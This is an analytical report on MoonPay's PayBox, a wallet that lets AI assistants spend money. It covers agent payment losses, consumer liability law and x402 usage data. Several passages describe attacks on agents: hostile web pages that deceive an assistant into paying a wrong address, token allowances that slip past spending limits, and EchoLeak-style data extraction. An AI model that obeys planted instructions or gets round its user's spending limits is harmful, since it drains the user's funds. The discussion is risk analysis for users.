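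In March 2025, AIXBT, an agent that comments on crypto markets on X, lost 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. Its developer said an attacker had broken into the dashboard that controlled the agent and queued two instructions, so the attacker didn't have to manipulate the model. The closest equivalent at PayBox would be an intruder who takes over a user's ChatGPT account and spends within the grant in autonomous mode.

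The third loss was mostly an error. In February 2026 a stranger on X told an agent called Lobstar Wilde a sad story and asked for 4 SOL, worth a few hundred dollars. The story may have persuaded the agent to send something, but it sent its entire holding of another token, worth about $250,000 on paper. The agent's developer, Nik Pash, traced the mistake to a restart, after which the agent had lost track of what its wallet held.

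A PayBox limit should catch a mistake of that size if PayBox values the token correctly. But the price of a little-traded token can be far from what anyone would pay for a large amount of it, and MoonPay doesn't explain in its help pages how PayBox converts tokens into dollars for its limits.

None of these agents needed a person's approval for each payment. The losses are therefore evidence about the risks of autonomous mode, but they provide little evidence about PayBox when the user approves every payment.

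### What the user's approval catches

MoonPay's strongest answer to its critics is the approval screen, which shows users a payment's amount and destination before they accept it. Someone who asked the assistant to pay a $40 restaurant deposit would probably notice a request to send $900 to an unfamiliar company.

But the screen shows what the assistant requested, and deception usually happens before the request. If a hostile page persuades Claude that a restaurant's payment address has changed, the screen will show the wrong address. A blockchain address is a string of about 40 letters and numbers, and hardly anyone knows the right one for a restaurant. Asking Claude to confirm the address is unreliable, because Claude has already been deceived.

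Users also get tired of approving things. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser security warnings. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about a site's encryption certificate, while Firefox users clicked through 33%. The difference suggests that the design and frequency of warnings affect how often people ignore them.

*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports similar evidence for AI agents. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But it does mean that a rare bad request arrives after many harmless ones, when users have learned to expect that approving is fine.

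PayBox users may be more careful, because their requests involve money and require a passkey. Still, they can use a fingerprint or PIN without reading the screen. VentureBeat reports that Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, has argued that it is unfair to expect ordinary users to spot these attacks.

Experienced people also approve bad transactions when they can't see what their approval will do. In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the crypto exchange Bybit. They had tampered with the web page that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so the page showed a routine transaction while the staff signed one that handed over control of the wallet. The staff's hardware devices displayed technical data that was hard to check against the page. To alter the page, the thieves had to compromise a supplier's software, which is much harder than planting text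 for a chatbot to read.

PayBox has a version of this problem with token allowances. On Ethereum and similar blockchains, a user can authorise another address to withdraw tokens later. The transaction that grants this permission moves no money, and its technical "value" is zero. Chainalysis, a company that traces crypto payments, has estimated that scams based on such permissions took about $2.7 billion between May 2021 and mid-2024.

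The approval screen that MoonPay describes includes a "value". If this has Ethereum's technical meaning, a user might see a familiar token, a function called "approve" and a value of zero, and conclude that no money is at risk. PayBox could avoid this by stating the effect plainly, such as "this lets the following address take all your USDC". Some other wallets already simulate a transaction and show which tokens will leave the wallet. MoonPay may do this too, but its description of the screen doesn't mention it.

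Approval in the strictest mode is still useful because theft then requires an inattentive or confused user as well as a deceived assistant. It works best for payments the user can check independently, such as a transfer to an address they have saved, and worst for unfamiliar DeFi transactions.

### The worst case in autonomous mode

In autonomous mode, the loss depends on the user's limits and on how soon they notice. For example, if PayBox allows payments of up to $100 each with no cap on the total, a deceived assistant that makes 20 payments of $100 before the user stops it spends $2,000. With a total cap of $300, the fourth payment fails and the loss is $300.

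More generally, the most that payments can take is the smallest of three amounts:

- the number of payments multiplied by the limit for each
- the total cap, if there is one
- the money in the wallet.

This leaves out borrowing, which can increase what an agent has available to spend.

If each payment took five seconds, twenty would take less than two minutes. PayBox emails users a record of what their agents do, but someone asleep or in a meeting would read it too late. Under its terms, MoonPay has no obligation to detect abnormal behaviour, so users can't count on it to notice twenty identical payments.

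MoonPay doesn't specify what period PayBox's spending limit covers, so it is unclear which of the two calculations applies. Roberts wrote that users could limit PayBox to purchases under $100, which sounds like a limit on each purchase. The name of the "Approve above limit" mode also suggests a per-purchase limit. Neither rules out an additional cap on total spending. Until MoonPay clarifies this, it is safer to assume that the $2,000 case is possible.

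If the limit is per payment, "Approve above limit" would not stop the 20 payments of $100 either. MoonPay says "high-risk operations" will still require the user's approval even when someone has stolen an agent's client key, but it doesn't define them, and a $100 payment might not qualify.

Rival wallets document their caps more clearly. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* describes a limit on the total value that can leave its agent wallet in any 24 hours, with a second approval step for anything above it. Circle lets users set separate caps for each transaction, day, week and month. The longer periods matter because a daily cap resets every day. At $300 a day, an attacker who goes unnoticed for a week could take 7 × $300 = $2,100, slightly more than the total of the 20 payments in the first example. A weekly cap of $500 would limit the loss to $500.

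Restrictions on sellers and contracts can reduce the loss further. If the grant allows only one grocery seller, a deceived assistant can buy too many groceries but can't pay a stranger, as long as PayBox enforces the rule. This protection is weaker if the grant allows a marketplace, where an attacker may be one of the sellers. It isn't clear whether the list of permitted merchants applies to an ordinary transfer to a wallet address.

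An assistant could bypass a spending limit by granting a token allowance, which lets the recipient withdraw tokens later without PayBox's approval. This could happen if PayBox counts an allowance as spending zero dollars. Turning off the agent wouldn't cancel the allowance, because it is recorded on the blockchain. Users can reduce this risk by restricting which contracts the agent may call, but many swaps on Ethereum-type networks need an allowance to work. MoonPay should state how allowances count toward its limits.

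The calculation also excludes passwords that PayBox releases to the assistant. Cross recalls EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract data through planted instructions without any action by the user. A similar attack might extract a password that the assistant has read.

Anyone who wants to try autonomous mode can keep the risk small by creating a separate wallet, funding it with only what they can afford to lose, and allowing only the sellers and contracts they need. Keeping the paying assistant away from email and unfamiliar web pages also helps, though this gives up much of the convenience that MoonPay advertises.

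### PayBox's record so far

Press coverage of PayBox's launch and its arrival in Grok mentions no theft or other security incident. This is only mildly reassuring, because PayBox was four months old at the end of November 2026 and attackers have little reason to target a product until enough people keep money in it.

A successful deception might also be hard to recognise, since PayBox's log doesn't show why an assistant made a request. Someone who lost $40 this way might blame the chatbot for a silly purchase and never report a theft.

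## Who bears the loss when a payment is wrong

The PayBox contract leaves almost every loss from a bad payment with the user, even if the user reports it. Consumer law can override parts of a contract, but legislators designed the rules on unauthorised payments around bank accounts and cards, and no court appears to have applied them to an AI agent that spends from a crypto wallet.

### The contract

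PayBox users contract with Launchpad Limited, the MoonPay group's company in the British Virgin Islands. In its terms, MoonPay calls Launchpad's services unregulated and warns that they lack the protections of the group's regulated services. Users can't complain to the islands' financial services tribunal or claim from a compensation scheme.

The most important clause treats a request as authorised by the user, "whether or not you reviewed it", if an agent client sends it with valid credentials and the grant allows it. That covers a payment Claude makes because a web page deceived it. It probably also covers a request from someone who has stolen a client key, at least until the user revokes the key. Another clause, written for MoonPay's command-line tool and extended to PayBox, excludes liability for losses from model error and "hallucination" (false information made up by an AI).

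The authorisation clause applies only where a grant allows the request. If a user caps payments at $100 and a fault in PayBox lets the agent spend $300, the user has not authorised that payment, and Launchpad has broken its promise to allow only what the user permitted or approved. But the user would still struggle to recover the money, because the contract excludes liability for lost cryptocurrency even when Launchpad's negligence or breach of contract caused the loss.

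The exclusion does not cover death or personal injury, fraud, or any statutory liability that a company cannot limit by contract. Only the last could matter to most users, so their position depends on which statutes apply to PayBox.

Launchpad gives no refunds for fraud or mistakes. Users also agree to cover Launchpad's losses and legal costs connected with the services, and the wording does not limit this to losses the user caused.

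Disputes go to 30 days of negotiation and then to private arbitration in the British Virgin Islands, under the islands' law and the rules of the London Court of International Arbitration. The court charges well over £1,000 to register a case, and each side normally pays its own costs. The contract bans group actions, so users can't share the expense, and a $300 claim wouldn't be worth arbitrating.

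### MoonPay's defence

In its FAQs, MoonPay refers card disputes to the card provider and tells wallet users to protect themselves with approval modes and spending limits. MoonPay calls PayBox "a control plane for credentials only", meaning that PayBox controls whether an agent may use a wallet or card, while the money goes directly from the user to the recipient. MoonPay therefore doesn't hold the payment and can't give it back. It also can't tell whether the user asked for the purchase, because it doesn't see the chat. The user does know, and can set a low limit or require approval for every payment.

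This is a fair answer when a user approved the payment or set a careless limit, but a poor one when PayBox itself fails, because users can't inspect the software that enforces their limits. MoonPay could promise to repay anything an agent spends beyond its grant, which would cost the company almost nothing if the software works as described.

The AI companies don't cover the loss. OpenAI leaves the risk of using apps with the user, and under Launchpad's terms the AI is not part of its service. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, concludes that US payment statutes do not settle disputes between a user and the company that enables an agent's payments. Courts would have to look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. A PayBox user therefore has reason to save both the chat and PayBox's log.

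Regulators may not readily accept companies blaming the agent. According to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, warned in September against using agents to shield companies from blame. Ferguson also said it was not the time for new laws on AI agents. Chargeflow sells merchants software for fighting payment disputes.

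### Unauthorised transfers in American law

The main American protection is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which regulators apply through Regulation E. It covers debit cards, prepaid cards and most electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. If someone makes an unauthorised transfer, the customer loses at most $50 if they report it within two business days, and up to $500 after that. A customer who doesn't report it within 60 days of the bank statement can lose everything taken later.

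A transfer is unauthorised if someone else starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. An official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the rule, creates a difficulty for AI agents. It says that if a customer gives a card or code to another person, such as a relative, and that person spends more than agreed, the customer bears the whole loss. The customer remains liable until they tell the bank that the person may no longer use the account.

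Lawyers disagree about how this applies to software. Goodwin treats it as largely settled that someone who hands credentials to an AI is responsible for what it does with them. Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) finds no clear framework in Regulation E for such disputes. *New Reg E Liability* (2026), an article by another law firm, Dickinson Bradshaw, raises the concern that banks, rather than consumers, might end up paying for agents' mistakes, because the rule requires banks to correct "errors", including incorrect transfers.

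Goodwin's reading is more likely to prevail when an agent chooses badly. A bank that sends the exact amount the agent requested to the account it named has not made an incorrect transfer in any ordinary sense. A payment the agent was tricked into making is harder to classify. The CFPB interprets a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the customer's card or code through fraud. In a prompt injection attack, the thief never obtains these but gets the customer's own assistant to use them. No court appears to have decided whether that makes the transfer unauthorised, and Chargeflow found no CFPB guidance on AI agents as of November 2026.

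The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for banks, acknowledges potential gaps in the law but has not called for immediate regulation. In American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming. Banks need to be ready*, its representative Chen describes a risk that people lose all their funds and don't know how to get relief.

### Whether the Act covers a PayBox wallet

These arguments help PayBox users only if the Electronic Fund Transfer Act applies to their wallets. The Act's duties fall on financial institutions. Regulation E defines these as companies that hold a consumer's account, or that issue an "access device" (a card, code or other means of reaching the account) and agree to provide electronic transfers.

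Launchpad's best argument is that it holds no account. The contract says that it neither holds nor moves the tokens. A user could reply that PayBox issues the credentials an agent pays with, and that no payment happens without its signature. But the Act defines an account as one that a financial institution holds, and with a non-custodial wallet it is hard to say which institution that would be.

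In *Rider v. Uphold* (2023), a case about a custodial crypto account, a federal court in New York accepted that cryptocurrency can count as "funds" under the Act. Later that year, in *Yuille v. Uphold*, another judge of the same court rejected a claim over a custodial account because the customer had used it to invest, and the Act protects only accounts opened mainly for personal, family or household purposes. On that reasoning, someone who uses PayBox to book dinners would have a better claim than someone who uses it to trade tokens.

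In January 2025 the CFPB proposed to interpret the Act as covering stablecoins and some crypto wallets, but it withdrew the proposal that May. Even a final interpretation might have been challenged, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Gygi (2025), writing in the *Fordham Law Review* about wire transfers, argues that the CFPB's view of the Act's scope should still bind courts because Congress expressly gave the agency power to decide on exemptions. If that is right, a future CFPB could do more to protect wallet users than a lawsuit over one lost payment.

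No court appears to have ruled on a wallet like PayBox. The Act probably does not cover it, because much of the Act is written for institutions that hold customers' money. If a court did apply the Act, Launchpad's authorisation clause would be much weaker, since the Act forbids contracts that waive the rights it gives consumers. Launchpad's exception for statutory liability would also limit the clause.

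In *Statement for the Record*, Rust (2026) notes on behalf of the Consumer Federation of America that the Act is almost fifty years old. Consumer groups want Congress to update it for newer kinds of fraud. The National Consumer Law Center argues in its testimony to Congress, *Fraud in Focus* (2025), that institutions will do more to protect people if they have to share the losses. That reasoning applies well to PayBox, because MoonPay has little financial reason to look for suspicious payments while its users bear the losses.

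### Card disputes

Credit cards come under a different American rule, Regulation Z, which limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. The limit does not apply if the person who made the payment had "apparent authority", meaning that the cardholder's conduct gave others good reason to believe that person could act for the cardholder. A shop has such a reason when it receives a valid card token from an assistant the cardholder connected. Whether software can have apparent authority is untested, though Goodwin thinks the standard arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions.

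Credit cards have a second protection that doesn't depend on who authorised the payment. Cardholders can dispute a charge for goods they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. They must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, and the issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. According to Goodwin, the merchant usually bears the loss.

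Visa has made its own rules less favourable to cardholders. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates its framework for agent payments to 18 April. Chargeflow reports that the 24 October edition makes the cardholder responsible for any action by the company that provides the agent payments. In return, that company must get the cardholder's consent, follow the cardholder's criteria, and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. Visa added no separate procedure for disputes over agents, and its rules can't take away statutory rights.

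PayBox's cards haven't launched yet, so these protections don't help anyone who pays through it. Some ChatGPT users can get them through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November. It lets American subscribers to the Pro plan pay with eligible cards and approve each purchase with Face ID or a similar check.

### Britain and Europe

British law on unauthorised payments is more generous to bank customers. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised if the payer consented in the way agreed with the provider. The provider normally bears the loss from an unauthorised payment unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. An agent can start a payment for a customer, but whether the customer's consent covered a particular purchase is an open question.

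In July 2026 the UK Treasury asked, in its consultation *Modernising payment services regulation*, whether its rules on consent and liability need updating for AI agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, and Chargeflow found no response by mid-November. The government also plans to bring some stablecoins into payment law, but only those issued in the UK or in a country whose regulation it recognises, so PYUSD and USDC might not be covered. Even if they are, the law might not protect customers if a wallet provider that never holds the tokens is not providing a payment service. On its British website, MoonPay warns customers that they "should not expect to be protected if something goes wrong".

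General consumer law may still weaken Launchpad's contract in Britain. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires traders to provide services with reasonable care and skill, and doesn't let them exclude that duty by contract. British law also treats compulsory arbitration as unfair to consumers for claims of £5,000 or less, whatever law the arbitration clause names. A British user with a $300 claim could probably go to a small claims court, but might struggle to collect a judgment from a company in the Caribbean.

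The European Union likewise limits a customer's loss from most unauthorised bank and card payments, usually to €50. Its crypto regulation excludes companies that only supply non-custodial wallets, according to the law's preamble. PayBox may not fit that description, since it also enforces limits and can refuse to sign.

The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026), would let consumers who use buying agents choose whether to confirm every contract, only some or none. These options closely resemble PayBox's three approval modes. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a summary by the law firm William Fry, adds that consumers would keep their normal rights even if they let the agent buy without asking. The duties would fall on companies that offer agents to consumers, so they would probably affect OpenAI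 and Anthropic more than MoonPay. The proposal excludes financial services, so it presumably would not protect token swaps.

William Fry also describes an August ruling by a US appeals court in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shops on Amazon. The court held, on the evidence so far, that the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. The case concerned a law against computer intrusion, so the ruling doesn't decide who pays for a bad purchase. But a court that applied the same reasoning would be inclined to treat an agent's payment as the user's own.

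### One $300 mistake, three ways to pay

Suppose an American asks an assistant to buy a coffee machine for about $100. The assistant misunderstands and orders one for $300, which the grant allows. Nobody has deceived the assistant, and the shop delivers the machine the assistant ordered.

If PayBox had paid with a credit card token, the user could ask the shop for a refund and then dispute the charge with the card issuer. A claim that the payment was unauthorised would probably fail, because the user connected the assistant and set a limit that allowed the purchase. A claim that the user did not accept the goods has a better chance, provided the user returns the coffee machine promptly and unused. The shop can answer that it delivered what the customer's agent ordered. With a debit card, the user would depend on Regulation E and the card network's rules, and be in a weaker position.

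If PayBox had paid in USDC over x402, the seller would have the money within seconds and no card issuer could reverse the payment. Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze tokens at an address, but it normally does so at the request of law enforcement and would not intervene in a dispute over a coffee machine. For a refund, the user would depend on the returns policy of the seller or an intermediary such as Crossmint.

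Buyers in Britain and the European Union would be better protected. They can return most goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, however they paid. This right is usually more useful to them than any rule on unauthorised payments, because they don't have to prove what they told the assistant. But it doesn't help if the seller has disappeared, and it often doesn't cover digital goods that the buyer has already received.

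The swap is the worst case. Suppose the user wanted to put $30 into an established token, but the assistant spent $300 on an obscure one that then fell by 90%. The exchange program delivered the tokens it promised, so the product isn't faulty, and there is no shop to return it to. The user can only sell the tokens for about $30, less fees, and lose about $270.

The section on decentralised exchanges in Launchpad's terms warns that tokens may be fraudulent or impossible to sell, and that Launchpad vets none of them. It covers interfaces in MoonPay's apps and accounts, which the contract lists separately from PayBox, so it may not apply to a swap made through ChatGPT. Even if it doesn't apply, that would hardly help the user, because the PayBox section and the general exclusion of liability lead to the same result.

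| How the assistant paid | Who might return the money | User's likely loss | What no court appears to have decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card token (not yet available in PayBox) | The shop, or the card issuer after a dispute | Often nothing beyond return postage, otherwise $300 | Whether an AI agent can have apparent authority |
| USDC over x402 | The seller | $300, unless the seller takes the machine back | Whether the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers a wallet like PayBox |
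| Token swap | Nobody, in practice | About $270 | The same question, and whether a wallet used for trading counts as personal |

A user who bought the USDC with a bank card would be unwise to dispute that purchase to recover a wrong payment. They received the USDC they paid for, and Launchpad reserves the right to pursue customers for losses from such disputes, including the value of the crypto.

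### MoonPay's licences and its bank application

MoonPay does run regulated businesses. New York gave it a licence for crypto firms in June 2025. That November, MoonPay (2025) announced that the state had also authorised its trust company to hold crypto for customers and trade directly with them. Neither approval changes the contract with Launchpad, which expressly excludes PayBox from the group's regulated services.

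In November 2026 MoonPay also applied to open a national trust bank. The Block (2026) reports that the application, dated 17 November, went to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that licenses national banks. The proposed MoonPay National Trust Bank would hold assets and convert money for customers, and would issue and redeem stablecoins. It would join the Federal Reserve but not seek federal deposit insurance. Exame's *MoonPay busca licença bancária nos EUA para serviços de stablecoin e custódia* (2026) adds that the bank would take no ordinary deposits and make no loans.

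The timing has more to do with stablecoins than with PayBox. From 18 January 2027, the GENIUS Act, a new US law, will generally require stablecoin issuers to have approval. Circle, Ripple and Coinbase already have final approval for trust banks of this kind.

MoonPay may well get its charter, but approval isn't automatic. Orrick's *OCC denies national trust bank charter application over alleged BSA/AML deficiencies* (2026) reports that the agency refused an application connected with a British payments company in July. State regulators had alleged numerous weaknesses in the company's anti-money-laundering controls and imposed a $4.2 million penalty. Exame reports that the Independent Community Bankers of America sued the OCC over these charters in October, arguing that it lets trust banks do the work of ordinary banks without taking deposits.

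Approval would change little for PayBox users as long as their contract stays with Launchpad. The bank's main business would be holding assets for other people, whereas MoonPay says it doesn't hold the assets in PayBox. Users might benefit indirectly if they bought a stablecoin issued by the bank, because a supervised issuer would then redeem it. That would protect them if the issuer ran into trouble, but not if their assistant spent the coins on the wrong item.

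The charter could matter more if MoonPay let agents spend from an account at the new bank. The bank would hold the customer's money, so it would be much harder to argue that no financial institution is involved. Customers would have a stronger claim to the Electronic Fund Transfer Act's protection against theft, although they might still be liable when an agent they had authorised made a bad choice. They would also have to rely on a custodian, and MoonPay presents avoiding one as PayBox's main attraction. MoonPay has not announced such an account.

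## How much such payments are used

In the PayBox launch release, MoonPay's chief executive, Ivan Soto-Wright, predicted that billions of AI agents would come online and that each would need to hold, move and spend money. Sceptics doubt that people want to pay this way, or that enough sellers will accept it. Roberts pointed out that a purchase works only if the merchant has prepared for agents. Bitcoinist liked the idea of paying inside a chat but asked whether people would do it.

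Soto-Wright's forecast could come true without helping PayBox. A programmer's bot that buys data for a cent needs a wallet, but not one attached to ChatGPT. Most of the available evidence concerns bots like this, rather than the purchases MoonPay advertises PayBox for, such as dinners and flights.

### PayBox's own numbers

There appears to be no public count of PayBox's users, payments or dollar volume. The more than 10 million wallets mentioned in the launch release are ones that Sodot's technology secures for other crypto companies. The Paypers gave no usage figure when PayBox came to Grok in August, and neither did EconoTimes' *Solana Names Five Projects in MoonPay PayBox Plugin Update* (2026) in November. The additions these articles report show that other companies' services work with PayBox, but don't show whether customers use them.

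Outsiders can't easily work out how much PayBox is used from blockchain records, because a PayBox signature looks like any other. MoonPay could clarify this by publishing how many people still make payments with their own money three months after joining. It readily publishes customer totals for the whole company but not this figure, which may mean that PayBox's numbers are not yet impressive, though four months is early for any payment product.

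### The launch giveaway

A giveaway gave some of the first users another reason to sign up. Cryptoast's *Jusqu'à 500 $ en USDC offerts ?* describes people on X who received seemingly random amounts of free USDC, from a few dollars to more than $500, after connecting PayBox to their AI. To take part, they apparently had to create a wallet, connect it to Claude or ChatGPT, and link their X account.

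An X user called Sailor, who drew attention to the giveaway, also reported failed connections to X accounts, congestion, and payouts that never came. Cryptoast worried about what data the process collected and whether people were unknowingly granting lasting access to their wallets. That caution was reasonable, since MoonPay itself warns that scammers use fake giveaways to get people to connect their wallets. This account of the giveaway is based on users' posts, and MoonPay does not appear to have published the terms.

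The giveaway makes early sign-ups weak evidence of demand. Someone who spends ten minutes on the set-up for a chance at $500 may never want an AI to book a restaurant. They would still count as a new user with a funded wallet and a connected chatbot, and might make a payment by moving the free USDC elsewhere. Giveaways can also attract people who open several accounts, though the X requirement probably made that harder. If MoonPay publishes a user total, it will reveal little about demand unless it separates people who came for the giveaway from those who kept using PayBox.

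### How many x402 payments there are

Payments made through x402, the open standard PayBox uses to pay sellers, appear on public blockchains, so researchers can measure them. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts them on Base, a blockchain built by Coinbase. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), written for TRM Labs, a company that traces crypto payments, counts them on three blockchains. Visa published totals with Artemis, a blockchain data company. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports Artemis' monthly figures.

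| Source | Period | Payments | Value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026, Base only | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Visa, after removing payments identified as fake or tests | May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| CryptoSlate | May 2026 | 2.9 million | $1.2 million | 41 cents |

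The averages are the total value divided by the number of payments. Two of the sources give different averages, with Visa reporting a fraction of a cent and CryptoSlate 52 cents. Visa may have meant the typical payment, since a few large payments can pull the average far above it.

In its coverage of the PayBox launch, Solana Compass cited 75 million x402 payments worth $24 million in the previous 30 days. The payment count is probably out of date. Ling and colleagues found about 145,500 payments a day on Base in the first half of 2026, or 4.4 million in 30 days. The 75 million looks more like the peak in November 2025, when Base alone had 64 million. An earlier CryptoRank article, *Analysts temper hype on x402, agentic AI commerce growth*, gives the same $24 million as the 30-day total on x402's own website. Two independent trackers put that total at about $3 million and under $2 million.

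Chainalysis gives the most optimistic reading. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports the company's finding that x402 payments on Base went from roughly 1,500 to over 138 million in about 15 months. More than 87% were for less than 10 cents. Eric Jardine, Chainalysis's head of research, expects exponential growth because more sellers will attract more buyers and vice versa.

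But 138 million is a running total, and use of x402 fell sharply after late 2025. Ling and colleagues count 137 million payments, 107 million of them in November and December 2025. Monthly dollar volume peaked at $5.15 million in November, according to CryptoSlate, and had fallen by 77% by May 2026.

### Telling purchases from tests and loops

A count of payments is easy to inflate when each payment is tiny. Someone with two wallets could send the same cent back and forth a million times, and the blockchain would record a million payments totaling $10,000, although nobody had bought anything. The owner may not even pay the network fees, because the facilitator, the service that submits x402 payments, usually covers them. Ling and colleagues estimate that facilitators paid about $356,000 in fees for all 136.7 million payments, or roughly a quarter of a cent each.

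Operators also have reasons to inflate payment counts. Public rankings order x402 services by number of payments, and promoters of some crypto tokens cite heavy traffic to attract buyers. On 1 January 2026 the largest facilitator began charging a fee for each payment, and traffic on Base had its largest sustained fall that month. Some of the biggest operators were winding down around then, so the fee may not be the only cause.

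The usual signs of fake trading don't work well here. On a stock exchange, thousands of identical trades at regular intervals look suspicious, but an honest AI agent that checks a price every minute produces the same pattern. Ling and colleagues therefore follow the money. They trace who funded each paying wallet, whom it paid, and where the recipient sent the money next, and then sort the payments into three groups:

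- **Fictitious:** a wallet paid itself, or the money went round a closed group of wallets and never left it. This was 21% of payments and 54% of their value.
- **Internal:** payer and recipient belonged to the same linked group, for example because one wallet had funded all the payers, but some money did leave the group. This was 64% of payments and 17% of value.
- **Unattributed:** the researchers found no link between payer and recipient. This was 15% of payments and 29% of value.

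In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times, then stopped within two seconds of one another. Another operator gave 337 wallets 40 or 50 USDC each, and those wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address, which returned 98% of the money to the original funder. The researchers classed these payments as internal rather than fictitious because the remaining 2% went elsewhere.

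Some "internal" payments may be real, since a company that runs wallets for many customers might fund them all from one account and settle real purchases among them. A careful operator can also hide the links, so some "unattributed" payments may be fake. The researchers therefore estimate real commerce over the whole period at between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts payments from apparently unrelated buyers to sellers listed in Coinbase's public catalogue, and the upper figure counts all payments that were not provably fictitious. The upper figure is more than 100 times the lower one, so the blockchain alone can't show how large the real market is.

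Hodge used simpler filters, removing wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. About half the money, $25.6 million, remained. Hodge then used two tests to estimate how much of that came from AI agents rather than ordinary scripts. The looser test counted wallets whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size, and 7.5% of the remaining money passed, or roughly $1.9 million. The stricter test also required months of activity and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller, and 0.6% passed, or roughly $154,000.

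These tests would miss many PayBox customers. Someone who pays a $40 restaurant deposit and buys $90 shoes has an average payment far above a dollar, so Hodge's method would not count their assistant as an agent. Hodge also acknowledges that an agent with a single job, paying one seller the same price every time, would look like a script.

Artemis keeps its filter secret so that operators can't design around it, but this also prevents outsiders from checking it. Four Pillars (2026), a crypto research firm, reports that the share of payments Artemis considers artificial fell from about 90% early on to between 20% and 30% in early 2026, and averaged 64% over the three months to 7 February. The firm interprets the decline as a sign that real activity on the network is growing. It may be, but the share also falls when fake payments decline and real ones stay the same.

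Counting too broadly can distort the dollar figures even more than the number of payments. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted every August payment on five blockchains that used the same signing method as x402. It found 18.3 million payments, averaging about $142. But 88% of the money went through a single bridge between blockchains and had nothing to do with shopping. The median payment on Base was 0.6 cents.

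### Who is buying and selling

Bitquery also tried to isolate the payments that software makes for itself. Two sources produced 83% of them. One was a wallet on Base that paid a single address about three times a second for 52 days. The other was a group of wallets on Polygon that made 5.7 million payments of one cent each, worth $57,000 in all. Without these two sources, about 2.2 million payments a month remained.

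Some of the remaining activity looks like real business. About 1,300 sellers on Base received ten or more payments in July, and roughly three quarters of them were still receiving payments in August. Of the sellers who received fewer than ten payments in July, less than 5% received any in August, which suggests that most were experiments. The median seller earned $2.50 in August.

Buyers are harder to judge. According to Chainalysis, the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes, and the share of wallets that received more money within 30 days rose from about 71% to 89%. Chainalysis takes this to mean that developers are paying for continuing work. However, the Turkish article *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı* explains that the share includes only wallets that had made payments on at least two different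 days, so it leaves out people who tried x402 once and gave up.

Persistence is also a poor sign of real demand. Ling and colleagues found that wallets making fictitious payments stayed active for a median of 220 days, compared with 16 days for customers of advertised services. An operator who runs a loop of fictitious payments has reason to keep funding it. The time of day at which payments are made is a better sign. Real customers' payments rose and fell over the day much more than those of the loops, as one would expect if they depended on people being awake.

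The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports an update by Visa and Artemis in which about 4,000 wallets accounted for 90% of x402 spending, excluding artificial payments. PayBox would need many more customers than that to become the mass product MoonPay describes.

The sceptics are largely right about sellers. In June 2026, Coinbase's catalogue listed 25,163 services that accepted x402 on Base, but they used only 811 payment addresses. Two of those addresses accounted for 77% of the listings and had earned about $2,234 between them. Only 249 of the 811 had ever earned $10. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites behind the listings, about half returned a request for payment. The catalogue leaves out sellers who never registered, and PayBox can reach ordinary shops through intermediaries such as Crossmint, so these figures understate its users' choice.

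None of this measures PayBox directly. Swaps and loans, which may well be what most PayBox users do, don't go over x402. Shopping does, so heavy shopping through PayBox should eventually be visible in x402's volume. If 100,000 PayBox users each spent $20 a month at x402 sellers, they would add $2 million a month, more than the whole network's volume in May. Hodge sorted the identifiable sellers on Base into AI services, financial services, data for developers, and speculative tokens. Travel and retail were not among the categories, though PayBox had been open for only six weeks when Hodge published.

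PayBox's design is also awkward for the tiny payments that x402 handles best. CryptoSlate notes that approving a payment by hand can cost more than the payment itself, and nobody will use a passkey 500 times to buy $5 of data. A customer making that many small payments needs the riskier autonomous mode.

### Shopping in a chat

Visa distinguishes agents that shop for a person, at ordinary consumer prices, from software that buys data or computing power for less than a dollar. It expects cards to suit shopping and stablecoins to suit the smaller purchases. PayBox's restaurant and flight examples are shopping, so OpenAI's experience may be a better guide to PayBox's prospects than x402 traffic.

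OpenAI reportedly withdrew Instant Checkout, its tool for buying from shops inside ChatGPT, in March 2026. In November, its plugin guidelines still described a test with selected marketplaces, so it may have cut the feature back rather than ended it. OpenAI also lets plugins send buyers to a seller's own checkout, and its launch of ChatGPT Wallet in November suggests that it hasn't given up on payments in chat.

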